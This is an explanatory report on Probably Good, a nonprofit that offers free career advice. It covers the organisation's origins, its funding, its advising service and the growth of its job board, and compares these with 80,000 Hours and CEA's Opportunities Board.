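# Probably Good's job board and one-on-one career advising

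## Why Probably Good was founded and who pays for it, 2020 to 2026

Probably Good is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Brothers Omer and Sella Nevo announced it in November 2020. Its small remote staff publish career guides online, and have run one-on-one advising since 2023 and a job board since 2024.

Probably Good grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Much of the movement's internal debate is about cause areas, the broad problems that a career or donation can address, such as global health, farmed animal welfare or AI safety. People who think these problems differ enormously in importance care a great deal about which one a graduate picks, while people who doubt that anyone can rank them with confidence care more about finding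 each person a good job in a cause they already want to work on.

80,000 Hours, the movement's older and much larger career-advice organisation, tends to rank problems. It publishes a list of the world's most pressing ones and has put risks from AI at the top since 2016. It is also one of the main ways people join the movement. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said it was important in getting them involved.

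### The gap in 2020

In April 2020, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd published *What will 80,000 Hours provide (and not provide)*, describing the services the organisation could not offer so that other groups could fill the gaps. He conceded that 80,000 Hours' articles were a common introduction to effective altruism but not the ideal one for many types of people.

The Nevos responded to a post of this kind from 80,000 Hours, apparently this one, and asked the organisation how a newcomer could help. They had given career advice locally for several years and helped found Effective Altruism Israel. Omer had run a technology start-up, and Sella headed Google's flood-forecasting project. When they announced Probably Good on 6 November 2020, they described it as a more general careers organisation, "more agnostic regarding different cause areas", for people who did not fit 80,000 Hours' priorities.

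Agnosticism meant that the founders would start from a person's values and circumstances and look for the most useful career within them. That person might live in a region with few charities, work inside a large corporation, or prefer to earn a high salary and donate part of it. When a recommendation depended on an unsettled moral or factual question, the founders would state the assumptions behind it. They did not intend to be agnostic about well-established empirical evidence, and they would refer people to 80,000 Hours or another specialist when that seemed a better fit.

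The breadth was partly an experiment. The Nevos hoped to learn which causes had the most unmet demand by covering many of them thinly, and they left open the possibility of specialising later. One option was to become a "router", their term for an organisation that helps people with their early decisions and then passes them on to experts.

Even the name Probably Good conveyed uncertainty. Several readers of the announcement disliked the name, and one thought it suggested a lack of ambition. The founders replied that they worried more about people following career advice without enough thought than about looking second-rate.

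### Three routes to impact

In an early planning document, Probably Good's founders described three ways they expected the organization to do good. Each depends on people behaving in a particular way.

The simplest route is to help people directly. People who cared about the long-term future and threats to human survival already had 80,000 Hours, and a new group, Animal Advocacy Careers, had begun to serve people interested in animals. There was relatively little guidance on global poverty, climate change, mental health or scientific research, and the Nevos thought most of it was shallow. They also thought that existing advice suited a narrow range of people and left out many professions and career stages. This route works only if the people it helps are willing to change jobs but fairly settled on a cause, since 80,000 Hours could also serve those who were open to changing both. The causes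 must also be worth the effort. Citing moral uncertainty, the founders argued that nobody can be sure which cause matters most, so all of them plausibly need good people.

Community building, by contrast, requires people's views to change. More than half of respondents to the 2018 EA Survey said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, so career advice evidently drew people in. The Nevos expected that advice accepting newcomers' current values would keep more doubters in contact with the movement, and that some would reconsider over time. The survey gives only limited support for this because it covers people who joined. It does not count those put off by 80,000 Hours' priorities or show whether a gentler introduction would have kept them.

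In the remaining route, a modest career change is a step towards what the founders called "priority paths". Someone might be attached to working on climate change, or unwilling to move abroad, and so be a poor candidate for the highest-priority work today, but an easier change now could lead to a larger one later. That is possible, but someone who finds a satisfying job at a reasonably good charity may well stay there. The Nevos' evidence was that most local EA groups take an open approach and do most of the direct outreach. They called this "at least suggestive", which seems about right, since it is evidence of what organisers believe but little evidence of what happened to the people they met.

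These routes are in some tension. A person who settles into global health is a success if every serious cause deserves support, but has gone only part of the way if global health is a stepping stone. In 2020, the founders listed how to evaluate success, in the short and long term, as one of their open questions.

### Deferring to 80,000 Hours

For about its first year, Probably Good advised most people to start with 80,000 Hours. The founders put up a trial website in March 2021, mainly to collect feedback, according to *Early Alpha Version of the Probably Good Website* (Omer and Sella Nevo, 2021). About half a year later they released a fuller version with more than twice the content. Probably Good still held that "the vast majority of people" would benefit more from encountering 80,000 Hours first. It recommended itself as a supplement, especially for people considering one of the careers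 it had profiled. It suggested itself as a first introduction only for people with a specific reason to hesitate over 80,000 Hours, such as an aversion to longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority.

The founders deferred to 80,000 Hours in large part because of quality. They described their own site as still fairly preliminary and 80,000 Hours as unparalleled in comprehensiveness. Their deference therefore depended on how good Probably Good's material was and how broad 80,000 Hours chose to be, both of which could change.

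### How the 2025 turn to AI changed the gap

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it thought could plausibly arrive by 2030. Niel Bowerman, its chief executive, said it mainly used "AGI" to mean a system that does at least as well as half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Existing articles on other subjects would stay online, but staff would do "little to no investigation" of careers outside AI. In the announcement, 80,000 Hours welcomed other organisations in the field, including Probably Good.

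The change affected some services more than others. Bowerman posted more detailed plans under the same announcement two weeks later. The share of podcast episodes about AI would rise from about 40% to about 80%, and 80,000 Hours would stop publishing new articles on unrelated topics. The job board would list fewer roles in global health, climate change and animal welfare, and would rely more on outside evaluators to find them. The advisors expected to keep speaking to much the same people, though with a somewhat higher bar, since they had for years favoured applicants who wanted to work on 80,000 Hours' top problems. Much of the gap in one-on-one advice therefore existed before the announcement, but the announcement made it more noticeable.

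Noah Birnbaum, an organiser of the EA group at the University of Chicago, said the group had been asking students at the end of its introductory course to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours. The organisers had already grown uncomfortable about presenting this as general career advice. Birnbaum now expected to stop, and asked where else to send people.

Several people in the discussion pointed to Probably Good. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the wider movement, called it "a natural home for many of these activities". Conor Barnes, who runs the 80,000 Hours job board, said that, roughly, his board covers threats to humanity's survival, Probably Good's focuses more on global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers' covers animals. In 2021 Probably Good was sending nearly everyone to 80,000 Hours, but by 2025 people were sending undecided newcomers to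 Probably Good.

One commenter argued, however, that newer and smaller projects could not replace 80,000 Hours' reputation and reach in the short term, and the difference in size supports this. 80,000 Hours spent about $10.4 million in 2024, while Probably Good's largest grant averages $1 million a year. 80,000 Hours had the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors in 2024. It has since grown to 50 staff, according to its *Half-year update* (2026).

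Probably Good now says the two differ mainly in breadth. In a reply to readers of its *We grew ~10x last year* (2026), it said that it covers more causes, audiences and kinds of service. As an example, it said it could advise someone who wants a view across several causes, then perhaps refer them to a specialist. It still covers AI safety.

### Four grants from one funder

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has largely funded Probably Good's growth. Its four grants total just over $3 million.

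| Date | Amount | Purpose | Funder's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $300,000 | General support | Other Areas |
| February 2023 | $455,800 | Career advice | Effective Giving & Careers |
| May 2024 | $250,000 | Online guides and career profiles | Effective Giving & Careers |
| September 2024 | $2,000,000 over two years | General support | Effective Giving & Careers |

Effective Giving & Careers is part of Coefficient Giving's work on global health and wellbeing, and it aims to help people use their donations and careers to improve human and animal lives. A separate team funds career work on global catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Effective Giving & Careers opened in July 2022, after the first grant to Probably Good, so it made only the last three grants. Because the money is general support, Probably Good can also use it to advise people on AI safety, but the staff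 who decide on further funding presumably want to see results mostly in health, development and animal welfare.

Probably Good accounts for a large part of this programme's work on careers. In an update on the programme's first years, Coefficient Giving put its commitments at $28 million by March 2025. About 13% of that, or some $3.6 million, went to helping people have more impact through their work. Probably Good's three grants from the programme total $2.7 million, roughly three-quarters of the careers funding if Coefficient Giving included all three in that figure. The other two careers recipients served doctors and mid-career professionals. Coefficient Giving saw Probably Good as the broad option, easier to scale and aimed more at students.

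According to the same update, most of the programme's grantees would have to shrink or close without its support, and career organisations were unlikely to raise significant sums outside the EA movement. Within the movement, they have few funders to choose from. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, having given it more than $20 million up to 2025, according to Wikipedia's *80,000 Hours*.

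The two-year grant should have run out around September 2026. As of early December, neither organisation seems to have announced a renewal, and no major new funder seems to have come forward. This is only weak evidence that the money has stopped, since funders often publish grants months after making them. More encouragingly, in its *Request for proposals effective careers*, which closed in April 2026, Coefficient Giving named Probably Good as a current grantee and said it wanted to raise the share of its portfolio that goes to careers, then around 20%. It planned to assess grantees with renewable funding on their usual schedule, but it is not publicly clear whether Probably Good's grant is renewable.

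### From the founders to Itamar Shatz

The Nevos had begun looking for a successor before the $2 million arrived. On 19 April 2024 Probably Good advertised for a chief executive or executive director. The website had drawn more than 100,000 page views in 2023, and the organisation estimated that about $1 of advertising could get one new person to read a whole article. It named "management capacity" as its constraint, which is not surprising given that both founders held senior jobs elsewhere when they started it.

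After the search, Probably Good chose Itamar Shatz, its head of growth. Omer and Sella Nevo moved to a newly established board. When a reader asked in 2026 how many people had applied and how much staff time the search had taken, Probably Good gave no figures. It replied that, in general, an internal round makes little sense for a tiny organisation with only one or two possible candidates.

Shatz was in the job by 5 December 2024, more than three months before 80,000 Hours announced its shift to AI. Probably Good was already recruiting with the new funding. One opening, *Groups and/or Advising Lead*, was for someone to run workshops with university groups, advise people one-on-one, or both.

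## One-on-one advising: the 2023 service and its 2025 replacement

Probably Good has run two versions of its free advising service. It opened the first in May 2023, later stopped it, and launched a largely new programme in April 2025. In both, an applicant fills in a form and, if accepted, has a video call with an advisor.

### The first service, 2023 to 2024

In October 2022, Probably Good advertised for an advisor with a deep understanding of effective altruism to meet "promising individuals" trying to get as much impact as possible from their careers. Coaching experience would help but was not essential. Probably Good's first advising lead, Vaishnav Sunil, belonged to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked on reducing the risk of catastrophic pandemics.

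The advising service opened on 16 May 2023. Probably Good (2023) offered to help people think through their plans, introduce them to experts and openings in its focus areas, and keep advising them afterwards. Applicants did not need to know anything about EA. When a reader asked whether the calls were mostly for people early in their careers, Sunil replied that he expected to accept people with a wide range of ages, experience levels and causes at first. He would then use what he learned to decide whether to focus on particular groups of people, and which ones.

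It is not clear what he concluded. Probably Good came closest to specialising in November 2024, when it began a two-month focus on careers in biosecurity, the effort to prevent and contain dangerous biological threats. In *Interested in biosecurity*, it invited people in that field to apply but kept advising open to everyone else. There seems to be no public count of how many people the first service advised.

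### Starting again

Sometime in the next five months, Probably Good stopped this programme and restarted it, in its own words, "(almost) from scratch". It has said little about what was wrong with the old one. Its 2024 grant funded the new one.

The advisor job had also changed by December 2024, when Probably Good told candidates that they did not need to know every cause in advance or become experts, as long as they were interested in learning enough to advise people well. Familiarity with the EA movement now mattered most for the role's work with groups. The advisor also had to be available across time zones from the UK to the American west coast.

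Probably Good resumed advising on 18 April 2025, a month after 80,000 Hours announced its turn to AI, but had started rebuilding the service before that announcement. 80,000 Hours helped design the service, and Probably Good called its input "instrumental". A university organiser asked whether the service could handle everyone finishing an introductory EA course, giving the example of about 13 people a quarter at the University of Chicago. Probably Good said it currently could and encouraged all of them to apply.

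In July 2025 Probably Good advertised for an operations specialist, whose projects would include upgrading its advising systems. *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025) reports that Probably Good had roughly doubled its advising capacity by 18 November. In May 2026 Probably Good reported that it had hired two advisors since the restart and reached more than 500 calls, which seems to be the latest public count. The advisors are apparently Rocky Schwartz, who was the contact for the relaunch, and Tom Rowlands, who had once received career coaching from 80,000 Hours.

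If all 500 calls took place after the relaunch, two people handled about nine a week between them while also running other programmes for part of that time. The number of people advised is probably somewhat lower than 500, because one person can have several calls.

### Who can apply, and who gets a call

Probably Good accepts applications from people at every career stage who want to do good in any of a range of cause areas. Some have a specific plan and want feedback on it, while others have barely started to explore. The audience may be a little narrower in practice, since *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping* (Hautala and Bauman, 2025) lists Probably Good's target groups as advanced students and early- to mid-career people. Career advisors started that list together at a conference in London, and Probably Good has taken part in the working group behind it.

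Applying is free and involves a short form. In an older copy of its advising page, Probably Good warned that its small team might not be able to meet everyone, but urged people who were unsure of their chances to apply anyway and describe their doubts in the form.

The form also includes a question about how the applicant heard of the service. When a reader asked in May 2026 how to refer someone, Rowlands suggested sending the person the link and having them give the reader's name there. He said he would watch for the name and that Probably Good always welcomed more "high-quality referrals". A referral therefore probably helps an application get noticed, but it is unclear how much it affects the decision.

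80,000 Hours is more open about how it selects people. *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* lists what the organisation looks for, including an analytical approach to career choice, some familiarity with 80,000 Hours' ideas, and interest in its priority problems, especially risks from AI. An automated system, developed from more than 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand, helps with the first stage. 80,000 Hours may act on the system's result without further human review when it is highly confident that the result matches its staff's judgment. Applicants usually hear back within about two weeks.

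Probably Good's announcements of the service and the older copy of its advising page don't include an acceptance rate, a typical waiting time or detailed selection criteria, though the current page may. These details would help people decide whether to apply and judge the service's results. If a service selects people who are already close to getting an impactful job, more of them will get one than at a service that accepts everyone, even if the advice is no better.

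People who are turned down can now use a chatbot that is immediately available to anyone. Addison, Luca and Cheng (September 2026) introduced it in *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)*. It can search the 80,000 Hours job board, remember a user's circumstances and send reminders about deadlines. Users gave it an average of 6.0 out of 7 in 911 ratings, but the rating request appears only after the chatbot's fourth message, so the average leaves out anyone who gave up sooner. Addison also warned that it sometimes gives poorly calibrated answers, and recommended discussing its conclusions with a friend or mentor.

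### Before, during and after the call

Accepted applicants fill in a reflection document about their current thinking. The call starts with the applicant's background, goals and uncertainties. The advisor then offers a view on the main questions, and the two try to settle on next steps. Applicants typically have one meeting, with some follow-up.

One advisee has described going through this process as a sceptic. They applied mainly because a friend encouraged them, and they expected a rejection because they had been turned down for career advising before. They also thought their plans were weak for lack of effort, and that more effort alone would fix them. They found filling in the document boring, particularly after a run of other applications, but useful. It gave the meeting a structure and put the obvious options on paper, which left time to look for ones they had missed.

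The call took less than an hour. The advisee thought that two of the advisor's suggestions would probably never have occurred to them. They could have managed a third alone, but much more slowly than with someone who already knew a lot of skilled people in the area. They also came away more motivated. They wrote this soon after the call, before they had much chance to act on the advice.

Another former advisee, commenting on the November 2025 announcement, praised the advisor's effort to understand their values and said that the resources they received afterwards were "highly tailored" to them. These accounts give a good idea of what a successful call is like, but they are much weaker evidence of what a typical call is like. Both come from people whom Probably Good accepted, and applicants who heard nothing useful have little reason to post about it.

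Even a sincere report that a call helped doesn't show that the advisee changed jobs. The sceptical advisee cited the record of Animal Advocacy Careers as a reason to trust career advising in general. A staff member there replied that the organisation had held about 100 advising calls in 2024 and so far knew of eight career changes that had resulted. She still considered advising one of its most successful programmes because those eight changes were valuable.

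Rowlands's answers to strangers on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, show what kind of advice Probably Good gives. A vet who was donating part of her income asked whether she could do more good by working directly on animal welfare. Rowlands was enthusiastic about her donations and said the comparison was hard to quantify. He guessed that founding an effective organisation against factory farming would do more good than her giving, perhaps by a lot, but would be more stressful. He suggested joining a charity's board as a less drastic step.

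He was similarly cautious with someone thinking of leaving an unsatisfying job, saying it was usually better to stay until they had a new one. He also offered calls to people leaving USAID, the US government's aid agency. His forum answers are practical and fairly conventional, and he often points people to other organisations' programmes, though a private call allows for far more detail than a forum reply.

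### What to expect on AI safety

People interested in AI safety can use the service, but the advisors are generalists. They are probably more useful for deciding whether and how to enter the field than for judging a technical research plan. Rowlands told a student organiser that engineers could suit "some parts of AI safety", as well as operations, international development, starting a charity, or developing alternatives to meat. To a would-be researcher he suggested Forethought, which studies the effects of AGI, along with institutes working on other problems.

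Probably Good may refer such a person to a specialist after the call. AISafety.com's directory *Advisors*, updated in March 2026, lists Probably Good as an active source of free guidance, alongside 80,000 Hours and Successif, which helps experienced professionals move into work on AI risk. It also includes services for particular groups, such as consultants, UK civil servants and professionals in Germany. The table gives Hautala and Bauman's figures from September 2025 for four of the larger services.

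| Service | Focus | Usual format | People advised per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Mainly AI risk, plus other top problems | One call, with introductions and resources | 1,400–1,600 |
| Probably Good | Many causes | One call, with follow-up | About 500 (uncertain) |
| Successif | AI safety, for people with at least five years' experience | Several sessions over a whole career change | 300–400 |
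| Animal Advocacy Careers | Farmed animals | One call of 30 to 60 minutes, with follow-up by email | 275–300 |

These numbers are rough. Probably Good's new service had been open for only five months, so its figure of 500 was presumably a projection, though it seems reasonable given the later count of calls. The figure for Animal Advocacy Careers looks high for an organisation that held about 100 calls in 2024 and was aiming for 200 in 2025.

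A reader who asked in April 2025 whether to go to Probably Good, 80,000 Hours or both was advised "to simply apply to both". That is sensible, since both services are free and the 80,000 Hours application takes about ten minutes. Someone already set on AI safety would probably gain more from 80,000 Hours, which knows the field better and has closer links to its employers, or from Successif if they have enough experience. Probably Good has more to offer someone who is weighing AI safety against another cause, or who is not convinced that AI deserves priority and wants to discuss that with an organisation whose main focus is not AI.

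### Headhunting and workshops

Probably Good's advisors also tried two other ways of helping people, both very part-time. One was headhunting, in which they suggested candidates to organisations that were hiring. They made more than 240 referrals for 11 roles, or about 22 per role. Probably Good did not say how many of the candidates were hired, but with only 11 roles, the number is unlikely to be large.

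The other was a set of free workshops, usually online, which Probably Good relaunched in May 2025 after an early pilot. In Probably Good's *New workshops on how to have a more impactful career*, it offered groups a choice of three:

- an introduction for students and others new to the idea that some careers do far more good than others;
- a session for people comparing several paths, using a framework called SELF, which stands for significance, efficacy, leverage and fit;
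- a practical session on job hunting for people already applying for impactful roles.

The job-hunting session was the one most relevant to AI safety. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on making advanced AI safe, hosted a version aimed especially at people looking for jobs in that field. According to BlueDot Impact's *How to (actually) get a job that makes a difference*, participants would spend about 90 minutes on finding openings, networking and writing applications, with exercises. They could then apply for one-on-one advising, so the workshops were also a way of finding advisees.

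Probably Good ran 18 workshops with more than 380 participants, an average of about 21 per workshop. Attendance varied, with event pages listing 69 attendees for EA UK's *Career Impact Workshop* and 15 for EA Barcelona's *Find a Role That's Good for You*. An advisor can reach many more people per hour through a workshop than through a call, but can't discuss each person's circumstances in as much depth.

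By May 2026 Probably Good had paused both programmes so that its advisors could concentrate on calls, though it still thought more ambitious versions were likely to be worth pursuing. For now, people who want a headhunter can use 80,000 Hours, where a team searches a database of candidates on behalf of employers, including for jobs that are never advertised.

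## The job board: from its 2024 launch to more than 1,600 roles

Probably Good's job board is a free, searchable list of openings that the organization thinks could do a lot of good. Each listing links to the employer's site, where people apply. The board opened on 6 May 2024, a year after the first advising service began.

In 2023, before it had its own job board, Probably Good kept a list of other organisations' boards and featured 80,000 Hours' board prominently. It warned that it did not endorse every job on those boards and encouraged readers to assess the openings themselves. With its own board, it could do more of that assessment for them.

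### What the board was for

Probably Good stated three aims for the board at its launch. It wanted to help people find promising jobs, including in causes that 80,000 Hours and Animal Advocacy Careers covered less thoroughly. It also wanted to point its audience to openings that "meet a high standard of impact", and to make the first step of a career change easier, whether that meant applying for a job or seeing an option for the first time.

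Probably Good intended the board for people who wanted to do good but might never have heard of EA. It thought many of them would otherwise search general non-profit job boards, which don't try to prioritise jobs by impact. It also wanted to help people who couldn't move, had family responsibilities or needed a certain salary. Several leaders of organisations in global health and other causes had also expressed interest in recruiting through such a board.

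One reader asked which jobs the new board would have that the existing ones lacked, and whether 80,000 Hours could add them instead. Probably Good replied that in its first week it already had more roles in global health and development than 80,000 Hours did, and that it expected eventually to have more in areas such as climate change, mental health and global aid policy. It also saw value in repeating jobs from other boards, because most of its audience arrived without knowing either of the other two organisations.

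This seems right, as long as the boards have different users. The Opportunities Board, a similar service run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), provides some evidence that they do. According to *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles* (2026), 48% of its visitors weren't using other popular boards, such as 80,000 Hours' or Probably Good's, to find EA roles. If that many visitors to an EA website don't use the other boards, there is probably even less overlap among people outside the movement.

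### Growth since 2024

Probably Good's *We're scaling our job board to help people find impactful roles*, from October 2025, reported more than 800 roles on the board, around three times the original number, which implies that it began with roughly 270. The count then doubled to more than 1,600 in less than eight months.

| Date | Roles | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 270 (implied) | Launch, with filters but no email alerts |
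| October 2025 | 800+ | More causes, regions and employers |
| January 2026 | 1,200+ | Custom email alerts and a filter for highlighted roles |
| April 2026 | No count announced | New interface, better alerts and a rebuilt system |
| May 2026 | 1,600+ | Public copy of the data and automatic link tagging |

Probably Good rebuilt the job board in April partly because its basic early systems had become a bottleneck on adding roles, as it explained in *Launching a massively improved version of our job board* (2026). It released the new version with some bugs still to fix and planned to go back to adding roles. It doesn't appear to have announced a higher count since May.

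These figures presumably count the jobs open at one time. Many vacancies close within weeks, so Probably Good has to keep adding new ones to maintain the total.

It is less clear how the growth affected the standard of the listings. Probably Good said it was adding roles from causes, regions and organisations that got too little attention in EA, which would increase the total without lowering the standard. But CEA describes Probably Good as having "a broader definition of impactful roles than we do", so some of the growth probably comes from a more inclusive standard.

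### How a role gets onto the board

Probably Good monitors a list of organisations for vacancies and invites anyone, including an organisation's own staff, to suggest additions to the list. Software copies the listings from employers' sites, and a person decides which ones to publish.

Some of those people are part-time contractors. The first duty listed in Probably Good's advertisement *Job Board Support Contractor*, which closed in August 2025, was to "review scraped job listings and determine which roles meet our criteria for inclusion". Contractors would also tidy the data, fill in whatever the software had missed, post the approved roles and check them afterwards. The job took 5 to 15 hours a week, and Probably Good described the work as "repetitive and often tedious".

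The advertisement called for attention to detail, consistency and comfort with tools such as Airtable, Claude and ChatGPT. Familiarity with career-related content was only a bonus. Contractors would apply internal guidelines, including to cases they hadn't seen before. The quality of the board therefore depends heavily on those guidelines and on which organisations Probably Good chooses to monitor. Probably Good did not include the criteria in the advertisement or in its main announcements about the board, so outsiders can't easily tell why a particular job appears or is missing.

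80,000 Hours, which explains its process in more detail, lists a role if it could help someone contribute to solving one of the organisation's chosen problems, or build the skills, connections and credentials to do so later. Staff normally look at the details for less than a minute when they know the hiring organisation and the type of role. They take longer over unfamiliar ones and sometimes consult outside experts. 80,000 Hours tells users to treat a listing as a positive signal and the absence of one as neutral.

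That is a sensible way to read Probably Good's board too. A listing means a job passed a fairly quick check against a standard, and an applicant still has to look into the employer.

Probably Good says that it and 80,000 Hours are stricter than CEA about removing expired roles, though it expects that difference to shrink. Removing them saves applicants from preparing for jobs that have already closed and keeps old vacancies from inflating the count of open roles.

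### Filters, alerts and tagged links

Users can filter jobs by cause, location, type of role and salary. At launch, the salary filter hid every job without a published salary. One user estimated that about two-thirds of the jobs had none, so setting a minimum would have hidden most of the board. Probably Good added the problem to its list of possible improvements.

The early users also wanted email alerts, which Probably Good didn't add until January 2026. Users can now set filters, enter their email address and get an email about new matching roles as soon as they are posted. In *Probably Good's Quick takes*, Probably Good (2026) called alerts probably the most time-efficient way to find relevant jobs. They are particularly useful for people who already have a job and would only leave it for something specific.

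Since May 2026, a public copy of the listings has also been available in Airtable, an online database tool. People can link it to their own database, filter it and have new entries sent to a Slack channel. A student group could, for example, use this to post only entry-level policy jobs in its own country.

Lorenzo Buonanno asked Probably Good for a plain data feed that programs could read, like the one 80,000 Hours has. He had built a script for his sister that collects jobs from Probably Good, 80,000 Hours, LinkedIn and other sources, has a language model score how well each one suits her, and sends her the best. It had sent about 130 roles in a little over three weeks. Probably Good said it didn't have a feed yet but planned to add one.

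Every link from the board to a job now ends with a short label naming Probably Good as the source, so employers that track where their visitors come from can see which applications began on the board. In October 2025 Probably Good had only offered to set this up with individual employers, but by May 2026 the tagging was automatic.

The tags will miss some people, such as someone who sees a job on the board but goes straight to the employer's site a week later, without the tag. The records also belong to the employer, so Probably Good learns about an application or a hire only if the employer or the applicant reports it. To catch more cases, it asks employers whose application forms ask where a candidate heard about the job to include "Probably Good" as an answer.

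### Highlighted roles and the case for looking beyond them

Probably Good highlights roles at organisations whose impact it is more confident about. In July 2026 it said these made up about 20% of the board, which would be about 320 of 1,600 roles. That is probably more than the whole board had at launch.

Probably Good has also called this the "highlighted orgs" filter, which suggests that it assesses employers rather than individual jobs. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, says it endorses the role, not the organisation. Users of Probably Good's filter may still need to ask how much a particular job contributes to the organisation's work.

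In July 2026, an organiser at EA Cambridge questioned the value of the other 80%. By then, CEA's Opportunities Board had added most of 80,000 Hours' full-time roles and most of Probably Good's highlighted ones. The organiser struggled to see why anyone would need another board, unless they wanted jobs "less likely to be impactful by EA lights", and added that recommending several boards made one-on-one conversations with members more cumbersome.

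Probably Good replied that there are "tons of impactful roles" outside the highlighted group, and many people interested in them. It thought it was fine to focus on the highlighted roles, but that considering both kinds would be right for many people because of "fit, absorbency, counterfactual impact, etc." It did not spell out the argument, but each of these factors gives a reason to look more widely:

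- **Fit** is how well someone suits a job. An experienced water engineer might do more good at a little-known sanitation charity than as a mediocre researcher at a famous one.
- **Absorbency** is how many people a field or organisation can take on. Some 320 openings, spread over many professions and countries, can't employ everyone who would like one.
- **Counterfactual impact** is the difference someone makes compared with what would have happened anyway. A popular employer may have a second candidate who is nearly as good, while an obscure one may struggle to fill the post at all.

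Absorbency is the most convincing of these arguments because it holds even if the highlighted organisations are much better. Most people who want those jobs will not get them and need somewhere else to look. The counterfactual argument is less certain. If a highlighted organisation does ten times as much good per employee as another charity, being slightly better than the runner-up there could still matter more than being irreplaceable at the other charity.

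People can apply for both kinds of job. The organiser's advice would suit a committed EA member with a strong chance at the best-known organisations, who can start with the highlighted roles and widen the search if necessary. It would be much less suitable for a mid-career nurse or accountant with no connection to the movement, and Probably Good built the board largely for people like that.

### AI safety and governance jobs

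The board covers many causes, including AI safety, but Probably Good has not announced how many of the roles listed are in AI safety. Users can get a current number by filtering the board, or its Airtable copy, by cause.

Probably Good recommends 80,000 Hours' job board to people interested mainly in AI safety and policy, and says it has "the clearest focus" on those roles. Employers on that board include research groups, think tanks and advocacy organisations. It has listed 11 openings at once at Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI systems for deception, and nine at Epoch AI, which studies and forecasts AI progress. It also lists jobs at policy organisations such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in the UK and Americans for Responsible Innovation in the US.

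Listing jobs at the companies building the most advanced AI is more contentious. Some people think safety staff there can reduce the danger, and others think anyone who joins helps the company move faster. Probably Good does not seem to have published a rule on this, and it isn't clear how many such jobs it lists, if any.

When an employer may cause harm, 80,000 Hours judges types of role separately from the organisation, partly because large and controversial organisations are often the most important ones in a field. It thinks it almost never makes sense to take a job that directly causes a lot of harm "for the greater good". Other jobs at the same organisation can be worth considering if they do good directly, make the organisation less harmful or build useful skills. When the choice is close, 80,000 Hours still prefers an organisation that is good overall, because working at a harmful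 one could change a person's values or signal support for what it does.

This policy allows for a safety job at a leading AI company without endorsing the company. If Probably Good's highlighting works by organisation, it would handle this case less well, because a safety research job and a sales job at the same company would get the same label.

The board could still be useful to someone whose interest in AI is less specific. In May 2026, Probably Good published an overview of problems that advanced AI could cause beyond the usual safety concerns, including extreme concentrations of power and the possible welfare of AI systems, with a list of relevant organisations. Someone choosing between that work and, say, preventing pandemics can look at both on one board.

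### How the three boards overlap

The Opportunities Board began as a place to find internships, volunteering and part-time work. Students and young professionals ran it for a long time. CEA took it over in early 2025 and added full-time roles in April 2026, after 80,000 Hours shifted its listings towards AI safety. CEA now says on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* that most of the board's opportunities come from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good.

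| Board | Strongest coverage | Where the roles come from |
|---|---|---|
| Probably Good | The widest range of causes and employers | Its own monitoring and public suggestions |
| 80,000 Hours | AI safety and policy, plus its other top problems | Its own monitoring, experts and public suggestions |
| CEA's Opportunities Board | EA causes, with internships and volunteering as well as jobs | Mostly the other two boards, plus direct submissions |

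The Opportunities Board showed 985 opportunities in August 2026. That is well below Probably Good's count in May, even though the Opportunities Board also includes items such as fellowships. Probably Good's highlighted roles could make up at most about a third of the 985.

Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours largely agreed with Probably Good's description of how the boards differ. He said his board selects roles for people who expect AI to transform society within the coming years, including jobs that build skills for later. He added that people with no strong view on that timing would find more variety elsewhere. He was glad to see several strong boards with different philosophies, and thought they might differ more as 80,000 Hours connected its own more closely to its advice chatbot.

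80,000 Hours also says its own job board may underrepresent jobs outside the US and UK, at new organisations and in fields where it has less expertise. Probably Good is trying to fill these gaps, and 80,000 Hours recommends Probably Good's board among the alternatives.

Sharing roles with CEA gives Probably Good a second audience for little extra work. The Opportunities Board had about 7,900 monthly visitors in July 2026, up from 1,500 at the start of 2025, and about 45% of visitors clicked through to a role. Probably Good says other organisations have also asked to use its listings, so some of its work may reach people who never visit its site.

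### What 150,000 clicks mean

In May 2026 Probably Good reported more than 150,000 clicks a year on roles, which it described as 38 times the figure for its previous evaluation period. That implies an earlier figure of about 4,000. The board opened in May 2024 and the new period began around the end of that year, so the earlier figure probably covers little more than the board's first few months. Almost any service that survives its launch will show a large increase over such an early figure.

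A month earlier, Probably Good had said the board grew "more than 5x in the last 12 months compared to the previous ones", with well over 100,000 clicks. If the latest year's total was close to 150,000, the previous year's was under 30,000. Both claims can be true, since the board could have had 4,000 clicks in its first months and several times that over its first full year. The fivefold figure better measures recent growth because it compares two periods of similar length.

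Much of the increase in clicks probably came from the board listing more jobs. The number of roles rose about sixfold between the launch and May 2026, so the typical listing may not have become much more popular. The board gets 150,000 clicks a year, or about 12,500 a month. For the 1,200 roles it had in January 2026, that is an average of roughly ten clicks per role per month.

A click means only that someone opened a link to a job. One person can open 20 links in an evening and apply for none of the jobs. People apply on the employer's site, where Probably Good can't see what happens. At the launch, a user asked Probably Good to show how many people had applied for each job, so that applicants could aim for neglected ones. Probably Good replied that this would be "challenging to pull off".

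The number of hires therefore depends on rates that nobody has published. If, for illustration, one click in ten led to an application and one application in a hundred led to a job, 150,000 clicks a year would produce 150 hires. If both rates were half as high, there would be about 38. Some of those people would have found the same job anyway, on another board or the employer's site.

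## The May 2026 impact assessment and what its numbers show

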